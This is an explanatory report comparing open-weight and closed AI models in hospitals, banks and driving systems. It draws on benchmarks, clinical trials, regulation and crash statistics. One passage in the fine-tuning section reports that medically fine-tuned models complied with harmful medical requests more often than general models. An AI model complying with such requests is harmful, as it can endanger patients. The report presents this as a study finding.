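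General and specialised models can also work together. In a study published in 2025, Swanson and colleagues had several copies of GPT-4o, a closed model, act as a research team under a human scientist. The team planned how to design nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. It chose specialised tools to predict protein structures, including AlphaFold-Multimer and Meta's ESM, both with published weights. The researchers made 92 of the designs, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus.

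Here the specialised open-weight models made the closed model more useful, so the two were complements in the strict sense. The reverse is less certain, because the team needed a capable general model for the planning, but not necessarily a closed one. DeepSeek-V3, which is open-weight, soon matched GPT-4o.

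## What does each contribute to medicine?

Hospitals often choose a model based more on where they may send patients' records than on which model performs best. They can host open-weight models themselves and use them on records that they would not give to an outside company. Closed models mostly do better in tests of diagnosis and have the strongest evidence from real clinics, although that evidence does not yet show that more patients recover.

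### Where a patient's record goes

Privacy law usually lets a hospital send records to a closed service only under certain conditions. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires the AI provider to sign an agreement that limits what it does with the data. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, also requires a contract and restricts transfers abroad. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how Taipei Medical University connected its three hospitals' nursing software to a HIPAA-compliant version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

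Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) write in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that hospitals in many countries do not let external language models handle clinical data. Their hospital in Bonn built a self-hosted system instead and tested it with DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how a typical closed service and the Bonn system each handle one radiology report.

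| Step | Closed service under a data agreement | Self-hosted model in Bonn |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist submits the report | The radiologist and the hospital's administrators can see it. | The radiologist and the hospital's administrators can see it. |
| The report travels to the model | It leaves the hospital in encrypted form, which outsiders cannot read. | It stays on the hospital's network. |
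| The model processes it | The provider's computers hold readable text, and the contract limits which staff may look. | The hospital's own server holds readable text, and only its administrators could look. |
| Afterwards | The provider may keep a copy for a period that the contract sets. | The hospital keeps the chat for at most 30 days. |

A closed provider has to decrypt a hospital's medical report before its model can process it. The hospital cannot check who has read it, so it relies on the contract. It can remove names and dates before sending the report, but this takes work, and an unusual medical history may still identify the patient.

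In Bonn, the application has no route to the internet, and its software shuts down if a forbidden connection becomes possible, so DeepSeek never receives the reports. This protection comes from self-hosting, not from the open weights alone. A hospital that used a DeepSeek model through another company's API would have to trust that company, just as it would have to trust the provider of a closed model.

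Self-hosting also leaves the hospital responsible for protecting its own chat histories and logs. In Bonn, the information security officer required a live audit, and the employees' representatives agreed only if nobody collected usage statistics to monitor staff. A small hospital without security expertise might protect its records better with a well-run closed service.

### Comparisons on test cases

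*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) provided an early sign that open-weight models could compete in diagnosis. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that an earlier study had used to test GPT-4. Llama's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 49 cases (70%), compared with 45 (64%) for GPT-4. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.35).

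Llama might have seen some of these cases in training, so the researchers added 22 that appeared after its pre-training. It did about as well on these, listing the right diagnosis in 16 (73%). But GPT-4 was 17 months old by then, so the study shows that an open-weight model matched a famous closed model, not the best one available. Each case was also a tidy summary that already contained the important facts.

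In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ordinary hospital documents. The models used discharge letters to grade complications after liver surgery at University Hospital Essen. The researchers ran four open-weight models in-house on all 650 letters, but gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro only 50, with names, dates and places replaced.

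On those 50 letters, both closed models graded 78% correctly and the open-weight models 60–70%, so the best open-weight model was only four letters behind. The open-weight models' scores of 75–78% on the full set are not comparable with the closed models' 78%, because half of the letters in the full set had no complications and the smaller set contained many more of the hard grades.

Open-weight models can nearly match closed ones at finding facts in a medical report. *Who labels best?* compared models at labelling reports of scans for blood clots in the lungs. The best open-weight models and the best versions of GPT-4 both reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. The score falls when a model misses findings or reports false ones.

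Conversations with patients are harder for AI models. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with another AI model playing the patient. To pass, a model had to ask about every important topic, order the right tests, respect limits on its actions and reach the correct diagnosis.

| Model | Type | Correct diagnosis | Passed on everything |
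|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 80.2% | 23.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 77.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 29.4% | 8.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 24.9% | 4.8% |

The open-weight models differ from each other far more than Kimi K2.6 differs from the closed models. DeepSeek V4 Pro diagnosed about 64% of cases correctly when it received all the patient's intake information at once, so a large part of its difficulty was handling the conversation. Kimi K2.6 is from April, and newer open-weight models may do better. No model did well enough to see patients alone.

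The ranking changes again in cancer care. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,586 decisions based on American treatment guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 37.2% right, the open-weight GLM-5.1 got 32.5% and GPT-5.5 got 30.2%. The difference between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other models, such as recommending treatment when they should have asked for more information.

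Zhang and colleagues count five of the nine models as open-weight. But according to *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), one of the five, Qwen 3.6-Plus, has no published weights, so a hospital could not self-host it.

Medical specialisation does not make up for a large difference in general ability. Google develops both the open-weight MedGemma medical models and the closed Gemini models. In its *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), MedGemma 27B answered 70.2% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *MedRealMM* (2026) similarly found that in Chinese online consultations, the best closed models did better than general open-weight models, which did better than specialised medical ones. The doctors who had originally answered the patients did better than all the models, mainly because they gave less harmful advice.

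### Results from real care

The largest studies of a language model in clinics come from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. Penda's AI Consult tool sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o during the visit. It then shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a warning the clinician must read before continuing.

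*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Slightly fewer of their patients later said they did not feel better (3.8% compared with 4.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and employed several of the authors.

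A later trial with no OpenAI authors measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed more than 9,000 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore help a little or not at all.

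The trial does suggest the advice was good. Experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. They also reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of it safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of cases, which may be one reason patients did not clearly benefit. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, but a case like that would barely affect the trial's average.

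Neither study shows that the model had to be closed. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult to work with any model, and Penda chose GPT-4o mainly for its speed and its ability to learn from a few examples in the prompt. Open-weight models have long matched GPT-4o on general tests, so an open-weight model could probably do the same job. GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient in the trial, so cost is not much of a reason to switch.

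Evidence from self-hosted models in hospitals is much more limited. In Bonn, 22 radiologists used DeepSeek-R1 for a week in July 2025 and then completed a survey. They rated it highly for translating and correcting reports. None saw a critical error in six of the ten tasks, including translation and simplifying reports for patients. But of the 16 who used it to draft conclusions from findings, three saw at least one error that could have harmed a patient. Most participants were junior doctors, and errors they missed would not appear in these figures.

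The hospital has since opened the system to more than 10,000 employees. Running DeepSeek-R1 required eight data-centre graphics processors, but the pilot never produced more than two requests at once, so the machine had a lot of spare capacity.

Smaller systems can run on a single desktop computer. HemaGuide, a tool for planning blood cancer treatment, uses an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on an Apple computer with 96 GB of memory, according to *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*. It usually takes about 39 seconds per case, and its agreement with specialists remained consistent across institutions. The researchers have not yet shown that it improves decisions or patients' outcomes.

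Limited memory can change which model is best. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a local system for breast cancer team meetings. Its developers chose between MedGemma 27B and the 70-billion-parameter Palmyra-Med. They could store MedGemma at 8 bits per weight (about 27 GB), but Palmyra-Med fitted only at 3 bits per weight (about 26 GB), which made its weights much less precise. MedGemma produced more complete case summaries, while Palmyra-Med often left out clinical details.

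### What fine-tuning adds and what it can damage

Local records can turn a small open-weight model into a good specialist. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, wanted a model that could read reports of head scans and say how recent any bleeding was. They had GPT-4o label 2,000 real reports with patients' identities removed, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-12B on the results. They then tested it on 100 reports that radiologists had labelled, using the average F1 score over four types of bleed:

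| Model | F1 | False alarms in 19 reports without bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before fine-tuning | 0.667 | 1 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on real reports | 0.845 | 0 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on invented reports | 0.645 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.850 | 0 |

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of reported findings that are right and R is the share of real findings that the model reports. The model fine-tuned on real reports found every acute bleed, so R was 1, but only about 85% of its acute labels were right, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.85 × 1 / 1.85 = 0.92. GPT-4o had the same score and over-reported acute bleeds in the same way, so the smaller model may have learned this error from GPT-4o, its teacher model.

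GPT-4o also wrote the invented reports, which would have been easier to share because they describe no real patients. Training on them did not improve the model. A second version, trained with a different method, raised false alarms in 8 of the 19 reports without bleeding. The test included only five bleeds of one type and six of another, so the exact scores are uncertain, but training on real reports worked better than training on invented ones under both methods.

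Fine-tuning can help even more with images that a model has rarely seen. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications* reports that MedGemma's score for classifying tissue under a microscope rose from 32.8 to 94.5. Specialisation helped less with open-ended medical questions. Doctors found factual errors in 15.4% of answers from the smallest MedGemma and 18.5% of those from the general model of the same size, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*.

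Medical training can also make a model worse at related work. On a test of reading laboratory reports, MedGemma 27B scored 69, while the general Gemma 3 27B scored 89. Medical training can weaken safeguards too. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which medically fine-tuned models complied with harmful medical requests more often than general models did. A hospital that fine-tunes a model should therefore test more than the task it trained for.

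There is less evidence about local languages. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) tested seven open models on Japanese pathology reports and found that the best model varied by task. It included no closed models, so it cannot show whether a Japanese hospital loses accuracy by using an open model to keep its reports in-house.

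### Correcting a fault

Suppose a model sometimes misreads the dose of a common drug. The provider of a closed model can fix the error for every hospital at once, but the same update might make the model worse at something a hospital has already tested, such as spotting allergies. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* notes that closed models often change without the provider saying exactly what changed.

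Closed providers reduce this problem by offering dated versions. Warmer and colleagues, for instance, used a version of GPT-5.1 from 13 November 2025. A hospital that stays on a dated version avoids unexpected changes but also misses fixes, and it has to switch when the provider withdraws that version. Mansuri and colleagues say this can happen within months, so hospitals have to keep repeating their tests.

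With an open-weight model, each hospital has to hear about a corrected version, test it and install it, and the developer may not know which hospitals are affected. A hospital that fine-tuned the old version may also need to fine-tune the new one. Some hospitals will probably keep using the faulty model for years.

Testing an update properly is a lot of work in either case. If a model gets 85 of 100 test reports right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a real drop to 80% could easily go unnoticed. Large hospitals have the resources for bigger tests, but many small ones would do better to share them.

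Hospitals can get some of the benefits of both arrangements from a software company that builds on an open-weight model. The company can freeze the weights, test each change and send the same fix to all its customers. The hospitals depend on that company, but if the company failed, another could take over the model.

### What medical-device regulators require

Medical-device rules depend mainly on what a product is for, not on whether its weights are public. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat patients. US law exempts some tools that advise clinicians, but only if the tools do not analyse medical images and clinicians can check the reasons for the advice themselves. A tool that analyses scans therefore falls under FDA rules whether it uses MedGemma or Gemini.

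A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. It can avoid repeated reviews by getting advance approval for a plan that describes what it will change and how it will test the result. A manufacturer that builds on a closed model depends on the model's provider to keep a version available and give warning of changes. One that builds on an open-weight model can freeze the weights itself, but has no provider to share the work of finding faults.

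In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs certification from an independent body. A hospital can make such software for its own patients without this certification if, among other conditions, it documents the software's safety and shows that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. This exemption could apply to a self-hosted model, but the hospital would take on much of a manufacturer's work.

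Bonn limited its system to helping with text and did not let it make clinical decisions autonomously. The hospital's compliance department concluded that it was a "deployer" rather than a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, so it concentrated on human oversight, transparency and a compulsory training course. But one of the system's tasks, drafting a conclusion from a scan's findings, is close to diagnosis, and more radiologists saw critical errors in that task than in any other.

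The Decoder reports that MedGemma's licence prohibits direct use for diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval. Publishing the model does not provide that approval, so anyone building a product for those uses has to obtain it.

### Which model for which work?

Self-hosted open-weight models are a good choice for extracting facts from identifiable records and for correcting or translating existing reports. They come close to closed models on much of this work, and staff can check the output against the original. Closed models are the safer choice for difficult diagnoses and conversations with patients, as long as a clinician is in charge. They also suit clinics like Penda's, which already keep their records in the cloud and don't need to buy expensive servers.

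Using both kinds of model can be better than choosing one. In the study by Mansuri and colleagues, the closed model produced the labels that made a private open-weight model useful. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 34.2% of all their cancer questions correctly, while at least one of Claude and the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 was right on 45.3%. The 11-point gain is an upper limit, because a doctor would still have to know which model to believe when the two disagreed. None of the nine models answered any of the hardest 42% of the questions correctly.

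The most useful missing comparison is a trial in which some clinicians use a closed model and others use an open-weight one. Penda could run it, since AI Consult works with either. The trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference between treatment failure rates of 2.0% and 1.6%, and more after allowing for differences between clinicians. Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day, so the trial would probably take months.

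## What does each contribute to finance?

Financial firms mostly get language models from outside suppliers, often as a closed service. They can freeze an open-weight model, test it and keep it next to their own data. This helps most with many similar decisions that an auditor may later question. Using an open-weight model can protect a bank from a supplier's outage, but it does little to stop many banks from making the same mistake.

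### What financial firms use language models for

Bankers use language models to summarise documents, draft credit reports and write code. Insurers use them to read claims, and traders use them to sort news and judge whether it is good or bad for a company.

The best adoption figures come from supervisors but are old for such a fast-moving field. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK firms used some form of AI, most often to improve internal processes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, collects further results in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Large pre-trained models, including language models, made up 17% of AI uses in the UK, and firms rated only about 12% of those uses as highly important to their business.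 In Switzerland, over 90% of the firms that used AI had adopted chatbots or similar tools, and many smaller firms relied entirely on outside suppliers.

In May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, expected that banks might make more use of generative AI for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

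These figures do not separate closed services from self-hosted models. They may also undercount the use of open weights, because the FSB found that some firms count outside models as their own after modifying them. Some banks combine features of both approaches. Goldman Sachs has given its staff closed models from OpenAI and Google alongside Meta's open-weight Llama through one internal platform. HSBC agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems, which gives it the privacy of self-hosting as well as technical support from the supplier.

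### From BloombergGPT to fine-tuning

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023 but did not publish its weights. It trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on general text and its own archive of financial documents, using about 1.3 million hours of graphics-processor time.

General models caught up almost immediately. Later that year, Li and colleagues compared published results for BloombergGPT with their own tests of GPT-4. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT's expensive specialised training still gave it a slight advantage in picking out the names of people and companies.

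FinGPT, an open-source project that also began in 2023, took a cheaper route by fine-tuning open-weight models. It used a method that leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

Instead of training a table of, for example, 5,120 by 5,120 numbers (about 26 million), the software can train two smaller tables, of 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120. Together they hold 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% as many. FinGPT puts the cost of fine-tuning at under $300, compared with roughly $3 million for BloombergGPT. Its version of Llama 2 scored 0.88 on a test of classifying financial news as positive or negative, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.83. But that version had been trained on examples of the same kind, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do other financial work.

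In more recent tests, neither open-weight nor closed models lead on every task. In *BizFinBench* (2025), Lu and colleagues tested 25 models on 6,781 financial questions in Chinese. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.0 on numerical calculation, just ahead of the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 63.2. On reasoning, OpenAI's o3 led with 83.6, and open-weight models trailed by up to 19.5 points. The researchers work for a Chinese financial software company, and questions in Chinese may favour Chinese models. These models are now old, but a bank would still be wise to test models on each task separately.

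### How a bank validates a model

Before a bank relies on a model, people who did not build it normally check it. They study its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and decide what it may be used for. The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because customers and markets change. US regulators call this kind of critical review "effective challenge". The reviewers need expertise, independence and enough authority to force changes.

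Current US guidance is looser than this description. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is not binding, and under it an urgent need may justify using a model before validation is complete. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a public request for information on how banks use these technologies.

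In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework suggests matching controls to the harm a failure could cause, so a simple program that can send payments could need closer control than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards either. The framework leaves room to adapt validation when a supplier keeps updating the model.

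Other US regulators are moving in the same direction. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions and risk levels for inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Banks must also still follow ordinary law, so a US lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, whichever model it used.

Validators can do much of their work without the weights:

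| Test | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with known outcomes | Possible | Possible |
| Change one fact, such as an applicant's postcode, and see if the answer changes | Possible | Possible |
| Repeat a decision from last year | Possible only while the provider keeps that version, and the answer may still vary | Possible if the bank kept the same weights, software and settings |
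| Study how the model processed the input | Mostly impossible | Possible, but the methods are immature |
| Check whether the model saw the test cases in training | Mostly impossible | Reliable only if the training data is public too |

The Federal Reserve guidance does not cover language models, but it shows how validators can assess a model when the supplier withholds code, data and methods. It says that comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining its theory. A closed model can pass that comparison. Open weights are a bigger advantage later, because if an auditor asks why the bank blocked a payment eight months ago, the bank can run the same model again.

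The last row of the table matters most to traders. They usually test a strategy on past data, but a language model may have been trained on text describing what happened next. In 2024, Sarkar and Vafa had Llama 2 predict companies' risks from earnings calls held in late 2019, and some of its answers mentioned a pandemic. Access to Llama 2's open weights did not prevent this. Traders can avoid the problem by testing only on events after the model's training ended, or by using a model trained only on older text.

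### Many firms relying on one model

Supervisors worry that a problem at one supplier could hit many firms at once. The FSB suggests that authorities judge this risk by asking how critical the service is, how few companies supply it, how easily firms could replace it, and whether its failure would affect the wider financial system.

The UK survey found that model supply had become more concentrated, with the three most common suppliers accounting for 44% of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers had about three-quarters. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites a much higher estimate for models, that three providers handle 88% of US companies' API use. Its author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer, and the estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The estimate also covers companies in general, so the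 UK survey is a better guide to finance.

A shared model can fail without going offline. If it misinterprets a central bank's announcement, every fund that uses it may sell the same bonds. Suppose ten funds each use a model that makes a serious error on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, five or more funds will be affected on the same day about once in 40 million days. If the funds all share one model and its errors, all ten will be affected on one day in 100. The average number of errors is the same, but ten funds selling at once can move the market.

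There is little evidence so far that this has happened. The FSB reports that few authorities collect data on it and that they have no direct measure of how AI models interact in markets. It cites a study that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. The link suggests some investors relied on ChatGPT, but it does not show that ChatGPT made them trade alike.

Regulators have become more worried in 2026, mainly about cyberattacks. In a letter to G20 finance ministers, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called for critical suppliers to be more resilient (FSB, 2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators have begun asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI and whether they can control autonomous systems. Scrutiny of Chinese AI could narrow banks' choice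 of open-weight models, since the strongest ones are Chinese.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and assess whether they depend too much on any of them. Firms also need a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function. European supervisors can directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, although many firms use those two companies' models through a designated cloud provider.

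### Do open weights reduce the risk?

The FSB expects open-weight models to reduce dependence on individual suppliers, because firms can store and run them locally. Japanese firms told their regulator that they use open-source options partly for this reason. How much protection they get depends on where they run the model and what goes wrong:

| Problem | Many banks use one closed service | Many banks run one open-weight model in one cloud | Many banks run one open-weight model on their own computers |
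|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service fails | All lose access | None lose access | None lose access |
| The cloud fails | Most or all lose access | All lose access | None lose access |
| The developer releases a worse version | Those on the latest version get it together | Only banks that install it get it | Only banks that install it get it |
| The base model misreads a type of news | All may make the same mistake | All may make the same mistake | All may make the same mistake |

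Open weights therefore help most with outages and bad updates, but only if banks don't run their copies in the same cloud. They help much less with correlated judgement. Fine-tuning on each bank's own data may make the copies behave differently, but it may not remove a weakness they all inherited. Qwen's 69% share of new adaptations of open models suggests that many supposedly different models already share a base.

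Choosing models from different developers protects against shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among models from the same developer, but the most accurate models also made similar errors even when their developers differed. Distillation could make this worse, because a Chinese open-weight model that a bank keeps as a backup for Claude may have been trained on Claude's outputs and share some of its flaws.

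Open weights also create a legal gap, because DORA's register is based on contracts and a bank that downloads free weights may have no contract with their developer. The FSB warns that pre-trained models bring third-party risk even without a formal contract. A paid arrangement like HSBC's avoids some of this problem but makes the bank dependent on a supplier again.

### Fraud alerts and loan contracts

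A hypothetical bank handles 20 million card payments a day, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent. These figures, like the prices below, are illustrative. A conventional statistical model scores every payment in a fraction of a second. It catches 90% of the fraud but also flags 1% of honest payments. That produces 18,000 correct alerts and 199,800 false ones a day, so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

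A language model could then read each alert alongside the customer's messages and recent payments, and select the ones that need a human investigator. At one cent per alert, a closed service would cost about $65,000 a month. Self-hosting, assumed earlier to cost $40,000 a month, would be cheaper if the bank's machines can keep up at busy times. Sending all 20 million daily payments to the language model would cost $200,000 a day, so the cheaper statistical model checks them first.

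The same bank reviews 40 complex loan agreements a month. If each has 200,000 tokens and the model reads it five times at $10 per million tokens, the reviews cost $400 a month. Missing one clause about when the borrower must repay could cost far more, so it makes sense to pay for the most accurate model.

| | Fraud alerts | Loan agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 218,000 a day | 40 a month |
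| Secrecy | Every alert contains personal data | Some agreements reveal unannounced deals |
| Accuracy | The bank soon learns from customers' complaints which alerts were real | A missed clause may stay hidden for years |
| Audit | The bank may need to rerun an old decision | A lawyer can check each answer against the text |
| Likely choice | Small, fine-tuned, self-hosted open-weight model | Best closed model under a data agreement, with a lawyer's review |

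The amount of validation data also favours different approaches for the two teams. The fraud team gets thousands of confirmed cases a week, enough to fine-tune a small model and notice quickly when it gets worse. The lawyers have far fewer examples. If a model misses nothing in 100 old agreements, its true miss rate could be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence range), so a lawyer has to keep reading the important clauses however well the model did in the test.

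A bank that would otherwise use a closed model for contracts may choose a self-hosted one when secrecy matters. If an agreement would finance an unannounced takeover, for example, the bank may want as few outsiders as possible to handle it. It could have a second lawyer check the self-hosted model's work.

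## What does each contribute to transport?

Closed driving systems have by far the best safety evidence, most of it from one company, Waymo. Open-weight driving models mainly help carmakers and hobbyists who could not train one from scratch. Both kinds have to run inside the vehicle, because getting a response from a distant server would take too long while the car is moving.

### Why the driving model has to be on board

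A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If a request to a server and the reply take 100 milliseconds, the car travels about 2.8 metres before it can react. A large model may need a second to answer, during which the car travels about 28 metres. If the car loses its connection in a tunnel for three seconds, it travels 83 metres without instructions.

This delay is a reason to run a model on board the vehicle, whether its weights are open or closed. Tesla's driving model is closed, and it runs in the car on a chip that Tesla designed. Brookings counts avoiding the delay as an advantage of open-weight models because they can run locally, while closed ones run in the cloud. That is a fair description of chatbots, but not of Tesla's model. Open weights help a carmaker that has no driving model of its own and does not want to depend on a supplier for one.

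### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, trains its own model, owns the cars and sends them updates. Its taxis are at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions.

By June 2026 these taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its taxis drive most. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so even allowing for chance the reduction is probably at least 85%.

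Waymo reports a rate of injury crashes, counting injuries of any severity, that is 82% lower than the rate for human drivers. People do not report about 32% of their injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, is a useful check on Waymo's own figures. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported. They found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate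 was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

One objection is that the average human driver is an easy opponent, often in an old car. Insurance claims partly answer it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers would be harder still. Researchers in New York tried this and put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but they later retracted the analysis because of problems with the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

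Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the safety case was unproven. That now looks too sceptical about Waymo in the cities where it operates, but he is right about robotaxis in general, because other companies do not publish the miles they drive. Waymo's figures also come from city roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so they are weak evidence about country roads. Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo reduces deaths.

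Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that central control lets a company update every car but does not guarantee that the update works. Waymo's taxis sometimes drove past buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company owned all the affected cars, so it could state in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, that every one already had new software. But in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update, though Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

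### Tesla's safety record

Tesla sells its system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to private owners. It is at Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The company's headline figure, as Electrek reports it, is one major collision per 5.3 million miles, about eight times better than the average American driver. Against Tesla's own cars, using figures that it published in February and that appear in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), the advantage is much smaller:

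| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| Average US driver | 660,000 |

Most of the eightfold difference disappears when the comparison is with a similar car that can brake automatically. The remaining factor of 2.4 may also be too high. In *Article 39*, a safety file for European regulators, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet statistics do not control for weather, traffic or time of day. Drivers may switch the system on when the driving is easy.

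Two US senators listed further problems in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June. One is that Tesla counts a crash against the system only if it was active within the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel ten seconds before a crash because the car has put itself in danger, Tesla's figure excludes that crash. The senators also say that Tesla is the only company that routinely blacks out the details in its federal crash reports. Without those details, it is hard to learn much from cases like the three additional deaths that *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found in those records.

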